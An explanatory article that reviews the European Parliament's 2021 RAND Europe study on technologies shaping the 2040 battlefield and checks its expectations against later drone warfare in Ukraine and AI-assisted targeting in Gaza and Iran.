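# The European Parliament's 2021 study "Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield"

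## What is the study, and how was it made?

The European Parliament published *Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield*, a study of emerging military technology, in July 2021. The study covers the technologies most likely to shape warfare by 2040 and the steps the European Union and its member states could take to prepare for them. Six researchers at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American policy research institute RAND, wrote it: Bellasio, Slapakova, Huxtable, Black, Ogden and Dewaele.

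The European Parliament's Subcommittee on Security and Defence (SEDE) requested the study. The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) then commissioned RAND Europe to carry it out, according to Pataki (2021), a summary that Parliament's research service posted on 5 August 2021 under the study's own title, *Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield*. Work began in July 2020, and the panel heard the results on 25 June 2021, according to the European Parliament's *STOA Annual Report 2021* (2022). The panel member in charge was Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian liberal who had also led an earlier STOA study on hybrid threats for the same subcommittee.

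Parliament set up STOA in 1987 as its scientific advisory body. At the end of 2021 the panel had 27 members, all connected to Parliament's committees or leadership, and it had published 21 studies that year on subjects ranging from deepfakes to crop protection. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), which houses the panel's staff, states in its publications that the authors alone are responsible for the content and that it does not represent Parliament's official position. The expectations in this study are therefore RAND Europe's, not Parliament's.

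Neither Pataki's summary nor the annual report describes the team's sources, any experts it consulted, or how it chose and assessed the technologies. According to both, the team worked out the implications of individual technologies, then looked at how these technologies interact with political, social, economic and environmental trends.

STOA classified the project as "technology assessment", its term for studying the effects of new technology on society, and not as one of the four foresight studies it published that year. It is still a foresight study in the ordinary sense, because it looks almost twenty years ahead and gives a structured account of possible developments to inform decisions. Such an account need not be complete or contain dated predictions or probabilities. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, said in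 a scope note to its own paper on warfare over the next two decades that the paper was not meant to forecast every potential development.

### The six technology clusters

The RAND Europe team sorted emerging technologies into six clusters: AI and data, including machine learning; robotics and autonomous systems; space technology, such as satellites; biotechnology; "technologies for the delivery of novel effect"; and human-machine interfaces. Pataki's summary has no examples for any of the clusters, so all the examples below come from works other than the study.

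Several of the dates come from a later synthesis. *The future of global conflict* (Cantafio Apitz and Marijan, 2023) pooled 20 reports on future warfare, including the RAND Europe study, for the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares. It estimated when military applications would be complete and qualified for use, so its dates are a rough guide to what forecasters of the period expected.

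One example of AI and data is geospatial intelligence, the analysis of satellite images and map data. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts it among the uses of AI that have been crucial to battlefield success in Russia's war on Ukraine.

One example from robotics is the SkyStriker, a loitering munition made by Elbit. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan cite a belief that the SkyStriker can find and attack predetermined targets by itself. They also cite claims that it can work with a human in the loop, so knowing a weapon's name may not be enough to classify it. A 2018 Parliament resolution,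 quoted in the European Student Think Tank's *Towards comprehensive regulation* (2025), defines lethal autonomous weapons as those "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets. It classes remotely operated systems as non-autonomous.

Commercial satellite communication in Ukraine is an example of the space cluster. In an analysis of the war, PubAffairs Bruxelles writes that space-based capabilities, which once mainly supported strategy, have become a "tactical dependency".

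Biotechnology is the cluster furthest from use on the battlefield. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan's examples include marine bacteria that work as sensors and, after 2035, genetic engineering and drugs that make soldiers more resilient or speed their recovery from injury. They gave both technical and legal reasons for the delay. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits biological weapons, and states differ in what research they allow. They still expected work on weaponised biotechnology to move faster than work on enhancing soldiers, even though the treaty bans such weapons. NATO's science organisation also expected a long wait, estimating that biotechnology would need another ten to 20 years to have its full effect on armed forces, as Inside Quantum Technology reported in *NATO Report Cites Data & Quantum, Space & Quantum*. On these estimates, five years with few developments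 in military biotechnology would be expected and would not count for or against the study.

In military usage, an effect is what a weapon does to its target, so the cluster "Technologies for the delivery of novel effect" plausibly covers both new kinds of damage, such as a laser burning through a drone, and new ways of delivering existing kinds, such as a hypersonic missile. Forecasters disagreed about how near these weapons were. The European Commission's *Battlefields (version 2021)* (2023) lists hypersonic weapons as already mature. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan saw few mature applications in 2023, expected wider use of hypersonic and directed-energy weapons between 2030 and 2035, and put operational high-energy lasers and non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons at 2040. Some of the disagreement is probably about the word "mature", since having a few missiles in service would meet a loose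 definition but fall well short of a stricter one.

Human-machine interfaces let people and machines exchange information or act together, and they range from the mundane to the very speculative. The Commission's page describes wearable sensors as mature and exoskeletons, powered frames that a soldier wears, as still in testing. The most speculative ideas come from *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a 2019 American report. The Austrian Ministry of Defence summarises its vision as direct neural enhancement, with further enhancements to eyes, ears and muscles. Organisation may matter more than the hardware. In a report published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a team working for the US Army's Futures Command examined which functions should stay with human commanders between 2030 and 2040, and what training would teach soldiers to ask their machines the right questions.

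The borders between clusters are partly subjective. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan also have six clusters, but theirs include quantum technologies and advanced materials, neither of which is a heading in the RAND Europe study. They combined human enhancement with biomedicine, and they left out space although the reports they read covered it widely. A missing heading is weak evidence that the authors overlooked a subject, since they may have covered it under another heading.

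### The general findings

The study's best-known conclusion is that technological change alone is unlikely to fundamentally shift the dynamics of the battlefield. According to the study, the uptake of new technology would depend on how armed forces adapt, including in their strategic thinking and organisational culture, and on wider social and economic conditions. The study offers three sets of policy options, covering capabilities, organisation and investment.

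The European Commission's position differs from RAND Europe's mainly in emphasis. The Commission writes on its page that emerging weapons are capable of "revolutionizing" the balance of force even when they make up a small part of an arsenal. But it also names a shortage of qualified people as the largest constraint on adopting them at scale, which is close to RAND Europe's point.

A second finding is that these technologies cannot be judged one at a time, because their effects depend on how they combine, and how European forces use them will depend on what adversaries adopt. Pataki reports that data is important to all six clusters, because access to data and control over it make much of the other technology possible. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan likewise concluded that disruption is most likely where armed forces combine two or more technologies. Their agreement is not fully independent,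 because the RAND Europe study was one of their 20 sources. They also observed that most of the literature still treats each cluster separately because combinations are so hard to forecast.

"Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield" predicts that war will remain uncertain and unpredictable, and that human factors will stay important, however much technology armies acquire. This goes against an old hope that enough sensors and computing power will remove this uncertainty.

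Finally, the authors expected new technology to affect both open warfare and sub-threshold activity, which is hostile action, such as sabotage, cyberattack or disinformation, that falls short of open war. They thought the technology might also blur the boundary between the two, and they wanted governments to give both equal attention.

### How to check a forecast before its date

By December 2026, a little over a quarter of the time between the study's publication and 2040 has passed. That is too early to judge the study conclusively, but four tests are already possible.

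One test is whether technology has moved in the direction the study predicted. This is the easiest test to pass, so the study deserves only modest credit for naming AI and drones in 2021.

Timing is harder to judge, because the evidence so far can only show that a predicted date was too late. That would be the case if soldiers already use in quantity a technology forecast for the late 2030s, but a technology that has not appeared by 2026 may still appear by 2040. Pataki's summary gives no dates for individual technologies, so the best available comparison is with the wider literature. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan judged that known military uses of AI and data analysis were likely to mature by 2030, and that regulation, ethics and slow technical progress would hold back autonomy and robotics until at least 2035.

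A third test is whether the study is right about the relative importance of the technologies. It could name every technology that later matters and still mislead readers about which deserve money and attention. Pataki's summary lists the six clusters without ranking them, so the claim about adaptation is the main statement about relative importance that anyone can check.

The last test is whether a study leaves out important developments. Security foresight has a poor record on this. Studies published after the attacks of September 2001 barely mentioned Russia's use of hybrid warfare and missed the global financial crisis altogether.

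The best evidence on what to expect from such tests comes from forecasts made in the 1990s about the year 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, assessed these in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They extracted 81 statements from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, the findings of a US Army project and a war novel by an army intelligence officer. One statement was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements within their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with partial credit in between, producing 637 assessments. Where the scorers disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the scorers who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

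A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require wide adoption by armies, because that depends on whether a war breaks out, and they wanted to grade the forecasts of technology separately from the politics.

The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 were at least half right, and 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that had made significant advances and was still attracting investment. The averages varied a great deal by category:

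| Category | Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 0.94 |
| Command and control | Information | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | Physical | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | Physical | 0.50 |

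The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical ones averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0044 if a half-right forecast counts as a success, and 0.035 if it does not). An older review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found the same pattern, with about 80% correct in computing and communications and less than half in other fields. Its author thought this was because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious.

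The split between physical and information technologies is not entirely clean. The study puts electromagnetic pulse weapons and high-power microwave beams in its cyber and electronic category, which is on the information side, though both are physical devices. Some of the 81 statements were almost certain to come true, such as the one that computers would be widely used on the battlefield.

Kott and Perconti's score of 0.76 also doesn't measure timing, because they counted anything that existed by 2020, however early it came. Another team, whose work they review, found only 14% of forecasts successful at horizons of 11 years or more. That team required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, or six years either way for a twenty-year forecast. The different rules may explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%.

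They did not test omissions, and they call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, because a country that fails to foresee a critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise.

This record gives some reason to trust the RAND Europe study's expectations about AI, data and sensing more than its expectations about lasers, which fall in the category where the earlier forecasters did worst. The record doesn't cover biological weapons, which Kott and Perconti excluded from their sample. They also excluded statements too vague to score, such as "growing role of information", and would have excluded several of the RAND Europe study's general findings for the same reason.

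## What did it expect of autonomous weapons, and what has happened since?

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven months after Parliament published the study, so there is a great deal of evidence on robotics. The two summaries of the study contain much less to compare it with. For the cluster "advanced robotics and autonomous systems", Pataki gives no expected degree of autonomy and no forecast about swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with each other, so each doesn't need its own operator). The European Parliament's annual report describes the study as an assessment of risks, challenges and opportunities but names none specific to robots, and neither summary contains the word "drone".

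Some of the study's general expectations apply to robots. The RAND Europe team thought new technology could make existing capabilities obsolete. They also noted that private companies, often from outside the traditional defence industry, were driving much of the research, and that the results were accessible worldwide. Small drones fit this description better than almost any other weapon because they began as a consumer product.

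Neither summary covers the law on autonomous weapons. Parliament wants meaningful human control over all lethal decisions, according to a briefing on military drones by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The briefing lists proportionality and accountability among the unresolved legal concerns.

### What other forecasters expected

The most specific date is still Cantafio Apitz and Marijan's "at least 2035". They drew it from their 20 reports taken together, so it is not the RAND Europe study's own prediction.

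The study expected autonomous sensors and machines working with a human in the loop to come first, and thought non-lethal uses such as reconnaissance and supply could follow. Its sources disagreed about when armed autonomous systems would be ready. The objections to such weapons were partly ethical, because nobody would exercise moral judgement at the moment of attack, and partly legal, because a weapon must distinguish soldiers from civilians and someone must answer for what it does. Another concern was that hacking, errors and accidents would be harder to control as machines became more independent.

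The age of the sources probably matters here. The synthesis came out in October 2023, but 16 of the 20 reports, the oldest from 2014, date from before 2022, when the full-scale war in Ukraine began.

Other forecasts from around that time differed. Participants at a conference held by Wilton Park (2023), a British policy forum, expected new technologies mainly to support existing forces before 2035, and drone swarms and autonomous systems to come afterwards. The European Defence Agency (2023) thought armed forces were already adopting autonomous systems rapidly. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Developing Future Capabilities* (2023) put the number of fully autonomous systems at "very few, if any". The US Department of Defense's *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* predicted a significant move by 2040 from a human in the loop to a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can step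 in but need not approve each action.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because autonomous functions can spread quickly through an army that has no fully autonomous weapons. A date for "autonomy" means little unless the forecaster specifies which function the machine will take over.

### Drones in 2021

Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020, and drones played a large part. *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence* treats the war as an early example of the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with loitering munitions making targeted strikes under limited human oversight. But the war was better evidence for the value of drones than for the value of autonomy, because not all the drones were autonomous. Crews on the ground flew the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 by remote control, while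 the Israeli-made Harop could either take orders from an operator or home in on radar signals by itself.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and loitering munitions had hunted down the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya a year earlier. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, among these weapons and classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to an operator. Some news outlets took this to mean that a machine had attacked people on its own for the first time.

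The panel, however, did not document a particular attack that a Kargu-2 had made in autonomous mode, or identify anyone the drone had killed. STM's chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though the company had an interest in saying so. When RAND Europe finished its study, it was plausible but unproven that someone had used an autonomous weapon in war.

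Drone swarms were mostly a research subject. At least eleven states had announced military programmes on them, according to *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*. Critics worried that interactions between drones, or between swarms, could produce unpredictable events and escalate a conflict.

In its 2021 assessment, the European Commission already counted drones and autonomous systems as mature and armed robots as still in testing. Its description of such weapons as a small part of the arsenal stopped being true in Ukraine within about three years.

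### How jamming led to autonomy

Ukraine had a few hundred drones at the start of the full-scale war. It then deployed thousands, later tens of thousands, and by 2025 was making millions a year, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). Russia followed. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine made more than 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024.

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. The pilot watches its camera feed through goggles and flies it into the target. This takes two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, and if it drowns out either link, the pilot usually loses the drone.

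Jamming became very effective. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. They also estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They did their fieldwork on the Ukrainian side, so both figures reflect what Ukrainian forces could see and chose to share. Drones can fail this often and still account for most of the equipment losses because they are so cheap. At that failure rate, a unit uses two and a half to five drones for each one that gets through, which is a good trade against a tank.

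Russia and Ukraine found two main ways to counter jamming. One is to replace the radio link with a thin glass fibre that the drone unreels behind it. The fibre carries commands and video, and jammers can't disrupt them. Russia was the first to use these drones in large numbers, in 2024, and Ukraine copied them. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break, but the pilot keeps full control until impact.

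The other answer to jamming is terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight after a person has chosen the target. It also solves the problem of losing the signal when there is no jamming. As a drone dives towards the ground, hills and buildings get between it and the pilot, so the signal is often worst just before impact.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs five to ten drones for each hit without the software and fewer than one and a half with it. Bondar relied largely on Ukrainian developers and officials, who have reasons to be optimistic, and her starting rate is lower than Watling and Reynolds's. Even half the claimed improvement would save many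 times the cost of a cheap camera and chip.

Weapon autonomy in Ukraine began largely as a way to cope with bad radio links, which partly explains why ethical objections did so little to slow it. In UNN's *AI in modern weapons*, the head of a department working on command systems says that ethical questions are not acute during the war, because efficiency matters most when survival is at stake, and that the debate will probably return after victory.

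### One strike, step by step

The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is an FPV drone with terminal guidance. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) showed an operator with the call sign Professor flying one at a test site in central Ukraine. A strike with this kind of drone goes roughly as follows.

A commander assigns an area or a target, often one that a reconnaissance drone has found. The pilot flies the drone there by watching the video, then looks for the target and decides whether it is the right one. If it is, the pilot marks it on the screen. The software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone to keep it centred. If the video cuts out a few seconds later, the drone carries on and hits what the pilot marked.

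| Step | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the drone to an area | Person | Person | Person |
| Find a target there | Person | Person | Software |
| Decide to attack it | Person | Person | Software |
| Steer the last stretch | Person | Software | Software |

A drone with terminal guidance isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. But it may be impossible to call the drone off in the last few seconds, even if a civilian walks into view. The same has been true of homing missiles for decades.

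The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which software flies cargo drones until the final minutes, when an operator takes manual control. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software works out routes for a whole group and keeps the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator can switch between them with one click.

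This is almost the reverse of terminal guidance, where a person flies the drone most of the way and software finishes the flight. An army with both has automated nearly the whole flight, leaving the person to find the target and decide whether to attack. Image-recognition software can already do a version of the target-finding.

### The position in late 2026

Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones. Kakissis reported in October 2026 that Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. People disagree about whether any of these drones are autonomous weapons. Laura Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) in May that the systems in Ukraine are "not really autonomous weapons as such", because a commander still gives the order to strike.

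Bruun is right if the commander is approving an attack on a particular tank. But if the commander is approving a launch into an area where the drone will choose which tank to attack, the weapon is autonomous under the usual definition, even though a human ordered the strike.

The best evidence for the second kind comes from Russia. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Russia began developing the technology in 2023. It now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and some designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Kryzhanivska also cites analysts who think Russia has been sending jet-powered attack drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems. The account relies on a Ukrainian investigation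 and describes what certain designs can do, so it doesn't establish whether any drone over Kyiv that day chose its own target. It is still considerably stronger than the evidence about the Kargu-2 was in 2021.

Swarms have developed more slowly. PubAffairs Bruxelles found that Ukraine's forces relied on limited teamwork between people and machines, because communications and reliability were not good enough for large autonomous swarms. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used small swarms, run by software from the company Swarmer, in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones at a time. The ministry's cargo system is a borderline case of a swarm, since one operator runs many drones but the software plans their routes centrally. Using it, the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month.

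Ground robots are now common, but most are not autonomous. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (2026) describes machines increasingly holding the front line. In November 2026, Russian sources reported an attack near Lyman by 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others built to blow themselves up, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. A month later, Ukraine's 429th Achilles Brigade and the manufacturer Tencore tested AI navigation on a ground robot in combat. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) calls this the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot. If that claim is even roughly right, people were steering most or all of the robots near Lyman remotely. Ground robots are harder to automate than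 drones because they have to get past mud, craters and rubble.

Ukraine has had perhaps its most lopsided success with uncrewed weapons at sea. According to The Republic of Agora, Russia's Black Sea Fleet has lost more than 30% of its strength to a country with almost no navy. Explosive drone boats did much of the damage, though missiles also contributed and sank the flagship *Moskva* in 2022. Operators generally steer the boats over satellite links, so these weapons too have had large effects with little autonomy.

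Drones have also created a need for cheap defences. Russia sends large numbers of Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones that it now builds itself, and a missile that can shoot one down may cost many times more than the Shahed. One of Ukraine's defences is the interceptor drone, a small, fast aircraft that costs a few thousand dollars and rams the attacker or explodes next to it. Air defence has spread well beyond the air force. In October 2026 Kryzhanivska reported that Nova Poshta, Ukraine's largest private delivery company, was shooting down Shaheds.

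### How the forecasts have fared

The study passes the easy test, direction, since robotics and autonomous systems already matter enormously in 2026.

Pataki's summary makes no predictions about timing that can be checked, but the wider literature did badly on timing. Terminal guidance met Cantafio Apitz and Marijan's standard for a mature technology roughly a decade before their date of 2035. They also got the order partly wrong, since software was steering armed drones into targets well before Ukraine's ministry announced its group-controlled cargo flights. Their date holds up better for large swarms and for ground robots that navigate on their own. The forecasters probably went wrong by assuming that law and ethics would hold back autonomous weapons as much in war as in peace.

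It is harder to say whether the study judged the importance of drones correctly. The best argument in its favour is that the war followed the pattern it described. The basic technology of the FPV drone already existed in 2021, and the armies then acquired more drones and reorganised to use them. Each side's choices also depended on the other's, with the jamming of radio-controlled drones leading to drones guided by fibre-optic cable or software. A paper by the Hague think tank HCSS on which of the war's lessons will last lists leadership and organisational quality alongside mass precision strikes by drones and other low-cost systems. RAND Europe returned to the theme in RAND's *Wartime innovation and adaptation*, a project for Ukraine's digital ministry, arguing that technological advances "do not happen in a vacuum".

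The study's claim that technology alone is unlikely to transform the battlefield is open to criticism. The Republic of Agora describes a battlefield so full of drones that vehicles can hardly move, which is surely a fundamental shift. Technology didn't cause this shift alone, since it also took factories, training and new units. But no technology ever acts alone, so almost no war could prove the study's claim wrong.

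The word "advanced" in the cluster's title is also a problem, because the robots that changed the war were crude and mattered because of their numbers. A member of Parliament who read only the summary in 2021 would have learned that robotics was important, but not that Europe needed to prepare for the ability to make cheap drones by the million. The full study may well discuss small drones at length, so this is a criticism of the summary more than proof that RAND Europe overlooked them.

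RAND's later publications put more emphasis on large numbers of drones and robots. According to Viktor Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training centre for drone operators, a RAND report on the future of warfare lists the mass deployment of drones first among eight trends. Another RAND report, described in ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, argues that AI-enabled robots could let an army field the larger force at a lower total cost, partly because it can store them for years like missiles. In the past, an army that chose quantity over quality had to spend more overall. These researchers could learn from the war in Ukraine, which the 2021 team could not. They agree with the earlier study on one point, that the fog of war will persist, and perhaps thicken, as armies use swarms of autonomous decoys to fool each other's sensors.

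## What did it expect of AI in command and targeting, and what has happened since?

Armies also increasingly use software to find the targets that drone pilots attack. The RAND Europe study covers this mainly in its cluster on AI, machine learning and big data. Pataki reports that data is important to all six clusters, and that new technology will give armies more ways to collect, manage and analyse it to gain an advantage. Satellites have their own cluster, but Pataki mentions them only in the cluster's title.

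The summary has little on risk, and Pataki doesn't mention AI that is biased, mistaken or deceived by an enemy, or the pressure to make decisions faster. The most relevant risk he includes is dependence on private companies, whose research is outside governments' direct or exclusive control. By 2026, that dependence had led to a public fight between the Pentagon and one of its main AI suppliers.

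### What American intelligence expected in 2021

The National Intelligence Council's *The Future of the Battlefield* covers the same two decades in more detail. The council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wrote the paper to inform its *Global Trends* report of March 2021. The council expected information to matter more than firepower, and thought the side that could collect, analyse and share vital information fastest would have the advantage. By 2040, it thought, cheap sensors might make forces easier to find than to hide, and military decisions made with AI would probably use real-time satellite data.

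The council also warned that machine learning does well at narrow tasks but makes mistakes when the input is confusing or unexpected, so an autonomous weapon might shut down, wander off or attack its own side in the chaos of combat. Enemies would target the networks, and an army that had spread out its forces could become "a disconnected and broken mosaic" if it lost its communications.

RAND Europe and the council agreed that forecasters need to consider how technologies combine, and that an army's culture affects how it adopts them. The council used stronger language, calling the technologies "potentially revolutionary", while RAND Europe doubted that technology alone would bring fundamental shifts. But the council also thought that doctrine would decide whether a breakthrough was truly revolutionary. It pointed out that in 1919 anyone could have predicted that the next great war would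 involve tanks, aircraft and submarines, but it was hard to predict how each country would use them.

### From sensor data to a strike

A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets or actions to a human commander. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how it works from Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. A strike goes roughly like this:

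1. The system gathers data such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition software searches the video and draws a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks whether the object in the box is what the software has labelled it as.
4. The system puts the target on a map with friendly forces and civilian populations, and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
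5. A user picks one and orders the strike.
6. Sensors show the result.

People are involved at steps 3 and 5, where they answer different questions. An analyst can correctly confirm that a building is the one on the list without knowing who is inside, while the person ordering the strike has to decide whether attacking it is lawful and worthwhile.

The military added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use it to list targets by category, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* says image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster, but nobody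 outside the programme can check either figure.

Much of the gain comes from putting everything on one screen. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the work once took eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

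### Ukraine's Delta

Delta is a digital map of the war that Ukrainian soldiers can open on a laptop or phone. Volunteers started it and the defence ministry later took it over. It combines drone video, satellite images and reports from soldiers and informants. In late 2024 the ministry said that its image-recognition software was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week.

PubAffairs Bruxelles concludes that AI has helped most in Ukraine by speeding up analysis and coordination, and that the practical gains came from adding it to existing systems. HCSS counts AI-enabled intelligence fusion, which merges many sources into one picture, among the war's lasting developments.

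Units can only use a shared map if they can connect to it, and those near the front often do so through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk said in September 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that he had also ordered SpaceX to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called that report inaccurate. Governments can also cut off users, as the United States did in March 2025 when it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it provides through a government programme.

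Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network about an hour before the invasion, and in December 2022 Ukraine's cyber agency warned that someone was sending malware to Delta users. The National Intelligence Council's warning that enemies would target connectivity came true within a year.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings and other sites as targets in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that during the fighting of May 2021 a system of this kind produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. In November 2023 the military said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, or about 430 a day.

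Another system, Lavender, identifies people as potential targets. Most public information about it comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, for an April 2024 article. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it despite knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in just over 200 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

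The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. But The Guardian found a recording from February 2023 in which an Israeli colonel described a machine-learning tool for finding Hamas members, though he also said that people made the decisions. The recording makes it hard to deny that such tools exist, but the 20-second and 10% figures still depend on the officers' accounts.

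### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The White House said on 8 April that American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. They hit 1,000 on the first day, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Senior officials confirmed that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions.

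The details of Claude's part in the war come from unnamed sources. Some told Bloomberg that Claude was central to Maven, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. The Washington Post reported that Claude and Maven together had suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed.

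CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also describes the scale and pace of the operations as new. It is hard to say how much of this is due to software, because the number of strikes also depends on the aircraft and missiles available, and planners usually choose many opening-day targets long in advance. Israel's average in Gaza was higher than the American average in Iran, although the two militaries may count targets differently.

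On the first day, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare, describing Central Command's preliminary assessment, adds that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately. But officials blamed human error, telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Klare considers it unclear whether AI played a role.

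Meanwhile, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude it was using. Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and insisted on keeping restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. American forces went on using it in Iran, partly because replacing a model on classified networks is slow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and never would be again.

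The dispute is good evidence for RAND Europe's concern about private suppliers, though it is less clear who should share that concern. A government may see a supplier's conditions as a loss of control, while someone who distrusts that government may see them as a useful check.

### Is someone who approves targets quickly in control?

Tech Brew reports that experts think human oversight is becoming a "rubber stamp". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Faster targeting makes this worse, because if a system proposes targets 700 times as fast as before, as Kochavi's figures imply, and the same share of mistakes gets past reviewers, the army makes 700 times as many mistakes.

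The armed forces answer that a person still decides, and that software gives this person a better picture. This argument has some merit. In 1999, when nobody was approving a thousand targets a day, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA got the location of its intended target wrong and outdated databases failed to show the embassy there. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 research review of how armed forces use such software, also includes possible humanitarian benefits among the opportunities, though its list of risks is much longer.

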